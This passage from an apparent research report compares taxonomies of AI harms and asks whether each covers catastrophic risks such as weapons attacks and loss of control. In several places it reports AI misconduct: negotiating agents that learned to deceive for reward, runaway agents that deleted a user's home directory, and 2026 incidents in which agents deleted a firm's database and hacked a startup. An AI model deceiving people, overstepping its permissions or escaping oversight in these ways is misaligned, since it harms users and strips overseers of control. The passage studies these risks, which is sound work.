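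Bender and colleagues also argue that language models do not communicate as people do. When people talk, they intend to convey something, rely on shared knowledge and keep track of what the other person is thinking. A model never shared thoughts with a listener during training, so its text is not based on any intention or "any model of the world". Readers find the text coherent because they are used to looking for a speaker's meaning and supply one themselves. Bender and colleagues therefore call a language model a "stochastic parrot", a system that stitches together word sequences by probability "without any reference to meaning".

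They also cite evidence from other researchers, who altered comprehension tests to remove accidental clues to the right answer and found that the models' success had depended on those clues.

These arguments claim at once that language models lack several different things, including an intention to communicate and a model of the world. A system could lack that intention and still contain an accurate model of how a computer network behaves. The claim about a model of the world matters much more for risk analysis, and it is also the easiest to test with experiments.

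### What follows from the theory

If Bender and colleagues are right, harm always depends on people misreading a model's output or exploiting the fact that others will misread it. On their view, a language model can't mean to deceive its overseers, because it has no intentions and no idea of what they believe. It also can't plan to avoid correction, so active loss of control seems impossible.

Bender and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They don't mention loss of control, even to argue against it or refer readers elsewhere, so it counts as absent under the rule adopted earlier. Biological, chemical and large-scale cyber attacks are absent for the same reason.

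Their theory does not explain the absence of misuse, however. They observe that someone might ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", knowing that the answer is not credible, and use it as a clue to what is in the training data. The user would then search for the original source. Their example is advice on avoiding tax, but the same method would work for someone looking for instructions on growing a pathogen. Like the extremist posts, which they expect to lead to violence, this method doesn't require the model to understand anything.

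"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns in its conclusion that applications built to mimic humans believably bring "risk of extreme harms". It doesn't say what the harms would be or how many people they would affect, so although the phrase sounds close to catastrophe, it is hard to count it as naming a catastrophic risk.

### What the authors said in 2023

The four authors did take a position on catastrophic risk two years later. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, told Reuters it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

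The authors replied in a joint statement published by DAIR (2023), an AI research institute. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as marking synthetic media, but called its "powerful digital minds" imaginary and its risks hypothetical. They argued that the letter drew attention away from present harms (a later section examines this charge). They also linked their criticism to their paper, writing that exaggerating what a system can do leads people to attribute agency to the software, when the companies that build it should be accountable.

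In the terms used here, the 2023 statement rejects catastrophic risk and the 2021 paper does not. Critics and admirers who cite the paper as dismissing existential risk are citing the wrong document. The statement may well express what the authors already believed in 2021, but the paper does not take a side, which is why the organizers of the pause letter could cite it for their own purposes.

### Systems that do not work

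Raji and colleagues write about AI in general and start from how deployed products have performed. They object to what they call the functionality assumption, the unstated belief that a system does what its makers claim. They think critics of AI make this assumption as often as promoters do. For example, auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can identify good employees. If it can't, there is no benefit to weigh against the unfairness, and the product should not be on the market.

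To show how systems fail, the team sorted 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology's failure caused harm. They arrived at ten classes in four groups and illustrated the classes with cases from the press and academic literature.

| Group | Class of failure | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Researchers at Harrisburg University claimed to infer criminality from people's faces. |
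| Impossible tasks | Practically impossible | Predictive policing needs accurate data on when and where crimes occur, which do not exist. |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice recognition marked 97% of the UK tests in an English exam as suspicious, and the Home Office began cancelling visas. |
| Engineering failures | Implementation | Idaho set disability assistance with a formula whose developers had to discard two-thirds of their records as faulty. |
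| Engineering failures | Missing safety features | Users could turn off a smoke and carbon monoxide detector by accident, because it responded to a wave of the hand. |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | Asked what to do during a seizure, Google's search returned a list of things not to do. |
| Post-deployment failures | Adversarial attack | People fooled face-detection systems with 3D-printed masks. |
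| Post-deployment failures | Unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's facial recognition searches. |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | ScaleFactor sold AI bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand. |
| Communication failures | Misrepresented capabilities | Amazon promoted facial recognition to police at a lower confidence threshold than it later said they should use. |

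Raji and colleagues call the fear of an agent so intelligent that humans lose control of it "extremely premature". They argue that anyone who fears AI will work too well must first assume that it works. They reject the concern only on grounds of timing and do not claim that the risk could never arise.

They criticize concerns about misuse more mildly. They accept that machine-written misinformation is a credible threat, and complain only that people who discuss it neglect the ordinary hazards of releasing a system that doesn't work. They do not discuss biological or chemical weapons. Their category for adversarial attacks doesn't cover such weapons because it concerns people who try to make a system fail, not people who use a working system as a weapon.

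The paper describes it as uncontroversial that loss of control is far off. The works it cites for this include a 2016 newspaper article by Kate Crawford and a 2018 article by Robert Atkinson, both published before GPT-3. The paper's own evidence is about benefit formulas, face recognition and medical prediction. This evidence convincingly shows that companies sell broken products, but it gives little indication of how capable the best systems were in 2022 or how quickly they were improving, because a few laboratories can build something that works even when the market is full of bad products.

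### Whether severe harm requires understanding

These papers help to separate two ways an AI system can do harm. In harm by failure, the system does not do what people rely on it to do, as with the advice about seizures. In harm by competence, the system does something well and the damage comes from what it achieves, as when a model writes working malware.

Competence in this sense does not obviously require understanding. A computer worm can copy itself across a network and disable the machines it reaches without understanding anything. In misuse, the attacker supplies the intention and needs only correct output from the model. Loss of control doesn't obviously require understanding either. The negotiating agents in the DeepMind taxonomy learned to deceive because deception earned a reward, and the effect on the other agent was the same whether or not they meant anything by it.

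A defender of Bender and colleagues could reply that a model needs understanding to produce reliably correct output. A system that only recombines familiar phrases will go wrong as soon as a task departs from its training data, and a laboratory protocol or a long plan to escape oversight has many steps where that could happen. This is a good reply, but it assumes that "understanding" means the ability to form abstractions that go beyond surface patterns. If understanding means having communicative intentions, a model could lack it completely and still get every step right.

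Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested whether models can form such abstractions. They described invented languages to several language models without giving examples of correct output, and chose rules that conflict with the patterns of ordinary text. In one test, when they listed rare letter pairs and asked for a story in ordinary English, these pairs made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's median output. When they described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it, the share rose to 57%. If the model had only been echoing its prompt, the two figures should have been similar.

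The models did much worse on a translation task in which the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. The best, a version of Qwen that reasons step by step, reached a median similarity of 0.65 to the answer key, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and two openly available models, OLMo and Llama, scored zero. Llama, the only model without further training to follow instructions, also produced results in the story test that could not be clearly distinguished from echoing. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore claim an existence proof that some models form some abstractions under some conditions. They explicitly do not claim human-like understanding, and the work is a preprint that reports only part of the project.

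In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) also conclude, from research on the internal workings of models, that describing them as mere imitators is becoming untenable, though they find that the mechanisms differ from those of human thought.

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the field "remains deeply divided" over the wider question of whether models understand what they read and write. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) quotes a work from the same year in which Bender and Hanna still hold that models only manipulate form, "with neither understanding nor communicative intent". The experiment with invented languages does not refute the claim about intent, but that claim does not limit how much damage a model can do. The claim that models cannot get beyond surface patterns would limit it, but that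 claim has held up poorly, and the coding agents now on sale make it even harder to defend.

### Whether severe harm requires a system that works

Raji and colleagues' argument about loss of control depends on what it means for a system to "work". They acknowledge that functionality is hard to define, and consider whether a system suits its intended use, matches the vendor's claims and meets people's expectations. A system that evades its overseers fails all three standards, but it is dangerous because it is good at other things, such as getting around restrictions.

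They also write that worries about misspecified goals presuppose that the industry can make AI systems carry out any clearly stated objective. That is fair for some versions of the worry, such as the machine that does exactly what its owner foolishly asked. But many researchers fear that developers will be unable to make a capable system pursue the objective they intended. Hendrycks and colleagues' category of rogue AIs, for example, includes systems that drift towards new goals. Such drift is clearly a functionality failure and would fit easily in a taxonomy of such failures.

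The strongest reply on behalf of Raji and colleagues is that even an incompetent system can cause a catastrophe if people depend on it. Their cases include a Michigan fraud-detection system that falsely accused more than 20,000 people, and a sepsis-prediction tool, used by hundreds of hospitals, that outside researchers later found to be poorly calibrated. The paper also discusses fatal crashes of Uber and Tesla vehicles, for which investigators blamed inadequate safeguards. Even without any advance in AI, a faulty system could kill many people if operators put it in charge of a power grid or the early warning of a missile attack.

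The Idaho case shows how such a fault can persist. Officials who heard appeals against the benefit formula said that questioning its result was "beyond my authority and my expertise". Their inability to correct the system is close to passive loss of control, but it does not meet the definition used here because other people could still intervene. Claimants sued, and a court ordered the state to disclose the formula, which exposed its flaws.

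Raji and colleagues recommend borrowing from the functional safety standards of the car, aerospace and defence industries, which treat possible malfunctions as a safety problem from the start. This may work better than testing for dangerous capabilities when the catastrophe would come from a system's failure, because an incompetent system could pass such a test simply by lacking those capabilities. The California law described earlier has a similar gap, since its definition of catastrophic risk apparently would not cover a hospital system that killed a hundred patients through a simple miscalculation.

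The taxonomy of failures is harder to apply to catastrophes caused by a model that does what its user wants. For example, a model might give a terrorist correct instructions for growing a pathogen. This case fits one of the ten classes only if the developer's failure to make the model refuse counts as a missing safety feature, and Raji and colleagues give no example of that kind.

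## How a literature review sets the boundary in the sociotechnical harms taxonomy

When researchers build a taxonomy from published work, a risk may be missing only because their search didn't find it. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) based *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* on 172 papers and reports. Most of the 11 authors were at Google, and they presented the taxonomy at AIES in August 2023. They asked how computing researchers conceptualize the harms of algorithmic systems, so they were studying a body of writing and only indirectly what AI systems might do.

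The taxonomy has no category for biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyber attacks or loss of control in the sense used here. Shelby and colleagues neither argue against these risks nor leave them to other literature, so this report classifies them as absent under the rule adopted earlier. The use of a literature review explains most of this absence, though probably not all of it.

### How the authors collected and sorted the literature

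Shelby and colleagues carried out a scoping review, a survey that maps the writing on a broad subject. In February 2022 they began searching the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a research database, for eight phrases:

- "algorithmic harm"
- "sociotechnical harm"
- "AI harm"
- "ML harm" (for machine learning)
- "data harm"
- "harm(s) taxonomy"
- "allocative harm"
- "representational harm"

The literature review included allocative and representational harm because these concepts had dominated machine-learning writing on harm since 2017. A system does allocative harm when it withholds something like a job or a home from members of a disadvantaged group, and representational harm when it reinforces a group's low standing, for example through stereotypes.

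The search produced 85 articles after the team removed duplicates. They then followed up citations, searched the output of non-profit and professional organizations, and drew on their own knowledge and contacts. The sources they name include the research institute Data & Society, the US standards agency NIST and the AI Incident Database. These steps added 125 items. The team then removed 38 items that failed the inclusion criteria or had no full text available, which left 172.

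Two researchers read every source and independently recorded how it described harm, giving each new kind of harm a code, or label. The team stopped looking for sources when further papers yielded no new themes, a point that qualitative researchers call theoretical saturation. They then merged and clustered the codes, repeating the process three times. If authors used one term in a cluster much more often than the others, that term became the category's name. The team wanted a manageable number of main categories for readers with little prior knowledge of harms.

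### Where a paper on catastrophe would drop out

The search would probably have missed a paper published in 2021 on AI systems that resist correction. All eight search phrases contain the word "harm", but the titles that the DeepMind team recommended for further reading suggest that writers on catastrophe tend to speak of risk, safety, misuse or alignment. The search covered full texts, so it would have found a paper that used "AI harm" even once, but an author in that field had little reason to use the phrase.

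The search phrases can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the items came from citations, organizations and personal knowledge. The review used these sources partly to find work that discussed harm in different terms. They could have led to the imaginary paper if one of the 85 articles had cited it or one of the authors had known of it.

The team did cite some writing on severe or long-term risk. The reference list of an earlier preprint includes *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, and *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, a 2019 article by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh. The published paper mentions malicious uses in its survey of existing taxonomies, and it seems to use the 2019 article as a source on unemployment and financial loss. These citations don't prove that either work was among the 172, but they suggest that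 the team knew of this literature and took from it what matched the rest of their material.

The inclusion criteria would not have removed the paper, because they admitted anything that discussed algorithmic technologies and their "harms or adverse impacts", and human extinction is plainly an adverse impact. The introduction defines harm more narrowly, as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". Shelby and colleagues can't have meant this definition strictly, because they want developers to anticipate harms before a product has users. A strict reading would exclude every harm that nobody has lived through yet, including AI catastrophe.

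Their stopping rule gives less reassurance than it may seem to, because saturation is relative to the literature being searched. A team that keeps reading papers on hiring software and face recognition will eventually stop finding new themes without having learned anything about virology.

Even if the paper had been included, it would probably have lost its separate label during coding. The team reduced 68 codes for harms to society to five subtypes, and 66 codes for interpersonal harms to four. For representational harms, where it adopted an existing taxonomy of image tagging, it reduced 14 codes to six. It therefore compressed its material most heavily in the areas where war, injury and failing infrastructure belong. Because the team chose names by frequency, one paper on loss of control among 172 would most likely have become an example under a broader heading.

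The taxonomy's coverage also depends on when the search was done. The team finished recording harms in July 2022. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), a paper on systems that act with growing autonomy, appeared at FAccT in June 2023 and is covered in a later section. Its abstract contains the words "algorithmic harm", so the same search would very likely find it today. Shalaleh Rismani, the second author of the AIES taxonomy, also co-wrote this paper. She doesn't speak for the taxonomy's other ten authors, but her part in both papers makes hostility to the subject an unlikely reason for its omission.

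### Five themes and their subtypes

| Theme | Initial codes | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Representational: unjust beliefs about social groups in a system's inputs and outputs | 14 | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating groups; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural and fixed |
| Allocative: unequal distribution of resources | 11 | Opportunity loss; economic loss |
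| Quality of service: worse performance for some groups | 10 | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit |
| Interpersonal: damage to relations between people, and to a person's sense of self | 66 | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations |
| Societal: damage to social systems | 68 | Information harms; cultural harms; political and civic harms; macro socio-economic harms; environmental harms |

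Many of the examples are based on measurements or on the testimony of the people affected. One study of speech recognition found a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Another study found that online advertisements containing the word "arrest" appeared more often beside searches for names associated with Black people. Some harms are much harder to measure, such as a user's feeling that a voice assistant was not made for people like her.

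### The nearest places for severe harm

Shelby and colleagues use the subtype "loss of agency or control" for cases where an algorithmic system reduces a person's autonomy, not for loss of human control over AI. Their main case is profiling, in which a system sorts people into groups in ways that affect their access to basic services. They also describe recommendations that draw users towards white supremacy or disordered eating, and creators who change what they post for fear that a platform will hide it. The table entry quotes a worker whose photo app showed them a picture of a dead parent in the middle of the day.

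Under this heading, the taxonomy also describes profiling as more damaging when people have too little ability to contest or remedy a system's decisions. This comes closer to loss of control in the sense used here, but it doesn't qualify because other people can still correct the system, as with the Idaho benefit formula.

Shelby and colleagues use "existential harm" for cases in which a system portrays people "in overly reductive terms", not for extinction. This use is even further from the term's usual meaning in writing on catastrophe. They place it under representational harms, in the subtype on fixed social categories. The wording seems to come from a 2014 article on technocracy by Sadowski and Selinger.

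"Technology-facilitated violence" covers deliberate misuse between individuals, which is a serious harm but not catastrophic misuse. It includes stalking, harassment, making or sharing sexual images without consent, and using connected devices to frighten a partner. In one case, a woman who had recently left a controlling partner found that the air conditioning in her car kept switching off. The manufacturer's support line told her that a second person was connected to the car's app.

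Shelby and colleagues cover the other candidates briefly. Under "diminished health and well-being", they mention physical harm and collisions in which an algorithm failed. Under "political and civic harms", they write that algorithmic systems may destabilize governance and serve as "weapons of war". "Macro socio-economic harms" include the widespread effects of financial systems that fail at scale, such as flash crashes, and "environmental harms" include damage to buildings. The taxonomy therefore includes military use, though only in a phrase, and flash crashes, although a crash is a malfunction and not by itself a loss of control. Shelby and colleagues note that other researchers have drawn up taxonomies of malicious use and cyber attack, but they do so to describe related work and don't say that they leave cyber attack to others. Large-scale cyber attack therefore still counts as absent.

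The categories could be used to classify a catastrophe after it happened. Deaths in a pandemic would fit under health, and the collapse of a government under political harms. But the categories don't distinguish harms by severity. The health subtype includes both collisions and the distress of a woman who kept getting advertisements for maternity clothes after a miscarriage. Shelby and colleagues also distinguish between harms to individuals, communities and society, but these levels describe whom a harm reaches, not how bad or reversible it is. A developer could therefore work through the whole list conscientiously without being prompted to consider mass death.

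Shelby and colleagues also observe that taxonomies of system failures often give little help in identifying who or what is harmed, and they organize their own by harm. As in any strict taxonomy of harms, a system that nobody can stop is therefore not included until it injures someone.

### The limits the authors state

Shelby and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on academic outlets and so missed the work of community advocates. The literature they read is largely Eurocentric, and they expect this to have shaped their descriptions. They also accept that there may be many kinds of harm scholars have not recognized. In the earlier preprint, they warn readers against treating the taxonomy as a final, comprehensive list.

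The paper also describes what it calls a paradox. A taxonomy makes analysis more systematic and less dependent on the assumptions of the people doing it. But it "arguably can hinder practitioners' imagination", and without continued reflection it can draw attention away from harms it doesn't list. A critic worried about catastrophe would make much the same complaint. However, the gaps the paper names concern marginalized communities and regions outside the West. Filling them would improve the taxonomy but wouldn't necessarily lead anyone to consider catastrophic risks such as pathogens.

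As a summary of what computing researchers write about harm, the taxonomy can hardly be faulted for omitting what they seldom wrote about under that name. But Shelby and colleagues also offer it to help practitioners evaluate a system comprehensively, and a literature survey is less suited to that purpose. Researchers publish on what they can observe, get funding for and find interesting, so they may not write about a harm that has not yet occurred.

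### What the disability review inherited

Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) adopt the taxonomy's categories in *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, presented at AIES. Their main search covered papers in the ACM Digital Library from 2019 to 2023 that mentioned disability, a term for AI or algorithms, and either "harm" or "bias". They restricted it to selected venues, including FAccT, AIES and accessibility conferences, and added a few sources from elsewhere. They kept 76 of 423 publications, excluding the others mostly because they mentioned disability only in passing or contained little about harm.

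They searched these papers for comments or testimony, from disabled participants or from researchers, that connected an algorithmic system with the well-being of disabled users. They found 175 instances of harm, labelled each with a subtype from Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy, and grouped them into 48 patterns. Every original subtype appeared except environmental harm.

Wang and colleagues were looking for harms beyond the original taxonomy too, and they report three new patterns:

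- Users with sensory disabilities may be unable to check a system's output. A blind person, for example, can't compare an automatic image description with the image.
- Organizations that want to meet accessibility requirements cheaply may adopt assistive technology too early, and so undermine the support that people already have.
- Systems may lend authority to the medical model of disability, which treats disability as a deficiency in the person.

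They placed the first two under quality of service and the third under cultural harms. The scheme could therefore include new findings as long as they were similar to earlier ones.

Papers about captioning tools and chatbots are unlikely to include complaints about a data centre's water use, so the lack of environmental cases in the review by Wang and colleagues does not show that environmental damage from AI spares disabled people. The same caution should apply to catastrophic risk, but here the reader has less help. Wang and colleagues noticed and reported the environmental gap because environmental harm was on the list they inherited, whereas loss of control was not on that list and so could not show up as a gap.

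The inherited categories only partly explain the absence of weapons and loss of control. The review also had its own search terms and concentrated on testimony, so it would probably have found nothing on either topic even if the original taxonomy had named them. But readers would then have known that someone had looked for them.

### A typology of risks from image generators

The same AIES conference in 2023 included a list for a narrower technology. Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, reviewed the risks of systems such as DALL-E and Midjourney, which produce a picture from a written description. They started from eight papers, added others by manual search, and arrived at 22 risks in three categories:

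- Discrimination and exclusion has nine entries. Most concern biased images, but the category also covers lost jobs and the psychological harm to workers who moderate a model's output before release.
- Harmful misuse has six entries, including sexual images of real people and of children, breaches of privacy and copyright, and cybersecurity threats.
- Misinformation and disinformation has seven entries, from fraud and the misuse of a person's likeness to political polarization and instability.

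Bird and colleagues write that their typology is "limited to immediate risks", and they credit this limit to DeepMind's taxonomy, which Kasirzadeh also co-wrote. They don't say how soon a risk must arrive to count as immediate. They also borrow the distinction between anticipated and observed risks, but redefine both terms. A risk is anticipated if researchers have predicted it and observed if researchers have investigated it empirically, so one risk can be both. They class copyright infringement as observed, citing evidence that about 35% of the images duplicated by the image generator Stable Diffusion carried an explicit copyright restriction.

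The overview table cites no studies of either kind for four of the 22 entries, including dialect bias and cybersecurity threats. Bird and colleagues were evidently willing to list risks they thought other researchers had neglected, so they could have added catastrophic risks. A gap in the literature therefore can't fully explain why those risks are missing from their list, although it largely can for Shelby and colleagues.

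Two entries come close to the subject. The one on cybersecurity covers convincing images in fraudulent emails and inputs that trick a model into harmful output, which are much smaller threats than an attack on a power grid. In their discussion of misinformation, Bird and colleagues also say that image generators could increase the risk of "conflict and state violence". A war could be catastrophic, but they give the point a single sentence and don't explain how fake images might start a war or how many people might die. Conflict is therefore, at most, covered only as part of misinformation. The taxonomy doesn't include biological, chemical or large-scale cyber attacks.

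Loss of control is harder to classify. "Absent" fits better than "referred elsewhere", as it did for pathogens in the DeepMind taxonomy, because Bird and colleagues don't name it or point to any literature on it. Their limit to immediate risks presumably excludes it, though, which could arguably count as a referral. Environmental damage is a clear case of referral, since they say they left it out for lack of space, explain why it matters and call for more research.

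The sociotechnical harms paper mentions artificial general intelligence once, in its policy recommendations, which suggest that better education in digital media could somewhat reduce public fear of it. This implies that some of the fear comes from misunderstanding, but it isn't an argument that the danger is unreal, so it would be a stretch to call it a rejection of the risk.

The narrow subject makes these omissions less surprising than those of Shelby and colleagues, who set out to cover algorithmic systems in general. A program that returns a picture doesn't make long plans or operate other software, so it has few ways to escape anyone's control. A more recent list from outside the two conferences supports this explanation. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025) took its categories from the usage policies of four image generators and three technology companies instead of from academic papers. The six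 categories are pornography, violence, disturbing material, illegal activities, copyright infringement and politically sensitive content. The list also mentions weapons, as something a violent picture might show.

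## Taxonomies built from incident records, model documentation and public complaints

Shelby and colleagues could list only the harms that researchers had written about. Other teams have built taxonomies from records, such as press reports of incidents, the documentation that developers publish with their models, and complaints on social media. Records usually give a taxonomy better evidence than a workshop does, because somebody has reported a case of nearly everything on the list. But a taxonomy built from records will omit any risk that has not yet produced a reported case, even if nobody decided to leave it out.

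### How a risk drops out of the record

An event can affect a taxonomy of this kind only after it has happened and somebody has noticed it, connected it with AI and made it public. The editors of a collection then have to accept it, and the researchers who use the collection have to give it its own label. For example, if a chatbot gives a user correct instructions for growing a pathogen but the user gives up halfway, there may be nothing to report. If the company's own testers discover the problem, they may fix it without telling anyone.

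The definition of an incident excludes further risks. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) that the two main collections they used define an incident as a single event, and that one of them requires it to be sudden. Harms that build up over months or years are therefore unlikely to appear. Passive loss of control would be one of these, because it does not happen on a particular day.

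Incident records also depend on what the press covers. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, found that reporting favours "acute, legally actionable, and media-legible events" over slow or private harms. If someone used AI to cause a pandemic, the press would cover it, so the absence of such an event from the records most likely means that it hasn't happened. Slow loss of control could be missing from the records even if it were already under way.

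### Taxonomies from press reports

*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of more than 1,500 AI incidents and controversies. It is a preprint with no conference listed, so it serves here as a comparison. More than 25 volunteers reviewed earlier taxonomies and human rights charters and wrote a first version. They tested it by making more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents, and revised the definitions where they disagreed on labels.

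The taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues has 69 specific harms in nine types: autonomy, physical, psychological, reputational, financial and business, human rights and civil liberties, societal and cultural, political and economic, and environmental. They write that they "deliberately focused on near-term risks and documented harms", although the literature they reviewed included Hendrycks and colleagues' overview of catastrophic risks. They complain that near-term harms get too little study and cite Hanna and Bender's article "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction", but don't themselves argue that catastrophic risks are unreal.

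The taxonomy includes extinction in its definition of "loss of life", which covers "suicide, extinction or cessation". In the earlier table's terms, extinction is folded in, under the same heading as a single death. The taxonomy defines "autonomy/agency loss" as people losing the ability to make informed decisions or pursue goals. This is about as broad as the definition of losing control that Chin, Chiodo and colleagues proposed, and it has the same drawback.

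Like other strict taxonomies of harm, this one does not classify causes, so neither a biological attack nor a system that nobody can stop would naturally get a category, whatever the records contained. The volunteers did let annotators mark a harm as "potential" if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely, but annotators must still attach it to an incident.

Li and colleagues combined reports from AIAAIC with those in the AI Incident Database, the other large public collection that accepts manually submitted reports, and kept the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They submitted their manuscript to the ACM, but it also does not specify a conference. They distinguish existential risks from "existing" ones, which have been observed causing harm in the real world, and cover only existing risks. They clearly leave existential risks for others to assess, since they call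 some investment in assessing them essential for long-term planning.

They started with two lists from earlier work. The first merged the categories of Abercrombie and colleagues with those of DeepMind's 2023 framework, and the second used Raji and colleagues' classes of failure. They revised both lists as they read, and ended with 41 harms in 12 categories and 14 ways in which systems or their users cause them. The 499 incidents produced only one harm that they had not found in earlier literature, which they call "overburdening ecosystems". The records were therefore more useful for testing and counting known harms than for discovering new ones.

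The records changed the list of causes much more. Li and colleagues found so many incidents of misuse that they added categories for them, since these incidents don't fit easily into Raji and colleagues' classes. Malicious use was one of the common causes.

Even this method needs some imagination. If a report didn't make clear whether anyone had suffered harm, the two coders assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. But they extrapolated only from events that had occurred.

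### What developers write about their models

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) draws on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, usually with a "model card" that describes each one. The paper has an AAAI copyright notice, so AIES is its likely venue, though the conference name does not appear in the text.

In July 2024 the site had 461,181 model cards. A keyword search found sections on risk in 64,116 of them, but about 85% of these sections contained nothing substantive, mostly because the developer had left the template unchanged. After the team removed exact copies, 2,672 cards remained, less than 1% of the total. The team used GPT-4o to extract each risk as a short statement, checked its output against human annotation, and removed further duplicates. The final catalogue has 2,863 risks.

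Rao and colleagues then compared three sources. For developers they counted all 37,401 mentions of a risk, including repeats. For researchers they used the 967 entries then in the AI Risk Repository, and for actual harm the 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in January 2025. Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxicity (44% of mentions) and technical failure (37%), which made up 27% and 24% of incidents. The other five categories show larger relative differences:

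| Category | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The incident records therefore contain many cases of misuse but little catastrophic misuse. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence campaigns for another 7%. Together they make up the full 22% of incidents classed as misuse, allowing for rounding, which leaves almost nothing for the remaining subcategory of cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

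"AI pursuing its own goals" accounts for less than 1% of the risks that developers on Hugging Face document and less than 1% of incidents. Researchers give slightly more attention to it and to lack of transparency, for which Rao and colleagues report a figure of 2.6%. The category for system safety, failures and limitations holds 37% of the developers' risks, but lack of capability or robustness accounts for 35 of those 37 points. Dangerous capabilities, which belong to the same category, can therefore make up about 2% of the risks at most.

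These percentages need to be interpreted carefully. The comparison counts repeats, so a paragraph that thousands of developers copied from one popular model counts thousands of times. The most thorough work on dangerous capabilities is also not on Hugging Face, because companies that keep their strongest models closed publish their test results elsewhere. The catalogue shows what people write on model cards, and they often write whatever the template suggests.

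Rao and colleagues also interpret the differences inconsistently. They call it forward-looking when researchers write more about a harm than the incidents would suggest, as with socioeconomic harm, because such harm is slow to appear. But they call it a blind spot when researchers write less, as with malicious use. Both readings may be right, but the percentages can't establish either. A share of the entries in a repository measures how often researchers name a risk, and there is no reason to expect it to match the share of incidents. The researchers' extra attention to AI pursuing its own goals could likewise reflect either foresight or what is currently fashionable to study.

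### Complaints on Reddit

Users may notice a problem before journalists or researchers do. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy from Reddit posts, but not comments. Most of the team works at Google. This report treats the paper as a comparison because it is still under review and follows the publication guidelines of CHI, a human-computer interaction conference.

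A language model went through 5.7 million posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 and picked out about 575,000 that described harm from AI. It reduced these to short concepts, merged similar ones until about 43,000 were left, and ranked them by the number of posts behind each. It then arranged the top 20,000 into 12 categories and 47 subcategories. The team gave it no existing taxonomy to copy.

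Two researchers then checked the result against the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. They judged 13 covered, eight partially covered and three not covered. All the subdomains closest to catastrophe and loss of control were partially covered:

| Subdomain | Nearest categories in the Reddit taxonomy |
|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | Failure to follow instructions; runaway agents |
| Dangerous capabilities | Cybersecurity; AI-assisted malware; media manipulation; political disinformation |
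| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Runaway agents; addiction and over-reliance; no human to appeal to |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | AI-assisted malware; tricking a model past its safeguards |
| Risks from several interacting AI systems | Runaway agents and other failures of autonomous tools |

"Partially covered" is a generous rating for some of these. A chatbot that ignores a formatting request has failed to follow instructions, but it need not have any goal of its own. The taxonomy lists cyberattack but not weapons development, so it omits biological and chemical attack.

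Rowe and colleagues did find some posts on the topics with partial or no coverage, but too few to justify a category. Ranking by frequency therefore removed rare subjects without anyone judging whether they mattered. DeepMind's likelihood test raised a similar problem, but its authors could have lowered the threshold for a severe risk, whereas a count of posts takes no account of severity.

The taxonomy has no category for catastrophe itself, but it counts fear of catastrophe as psychological harm. The team kept discussions of hypothetical harm only if they expressed distress, so a post that calmly argued that AI might cause human extinction would be left out. The subcategory for anxiety and existential distress has 40,959 posts, though it also covers anxiety about jobs, which many of them may be about.

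The taxonomy's subcategory on runaway agents has 8,933 posts, most about programs that took consequential actions the user had not approved and could not stop in time. One user reported that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Nobody verified these accounts, and the subcategory also includes programs that just got stuck in a loop and ran up a bill. The taxonomy therefore includes loss of control, but at its mildest degree, which Stix and colleagues call "deviation". Such complaints rose steeply in early 2026, as tools that act on a user's behalf spread, so the method can detect a new kind of failure within months.

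### Where the incidents of 2026 would go

Larger failures of this kind have also reached the press. Rowe and colleagues cite reports by The Guardian on two of them: in April 2026 an agent running on Anthropic's Claude had deleted a firm's entire database, and in July a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked the startup Hugging Face. Both were sudden, public events with an identifiable victim, so they easily meet the conditions for entering an incident collection. The label they would get is less certain. The table gives the most natural choices under the definitions in each scheme:

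| Scheme | Deleted database | Hacked startup |
|---|---|---|
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Damage to business operations or infrastructure | The same, possibly with loss of confidentiality |
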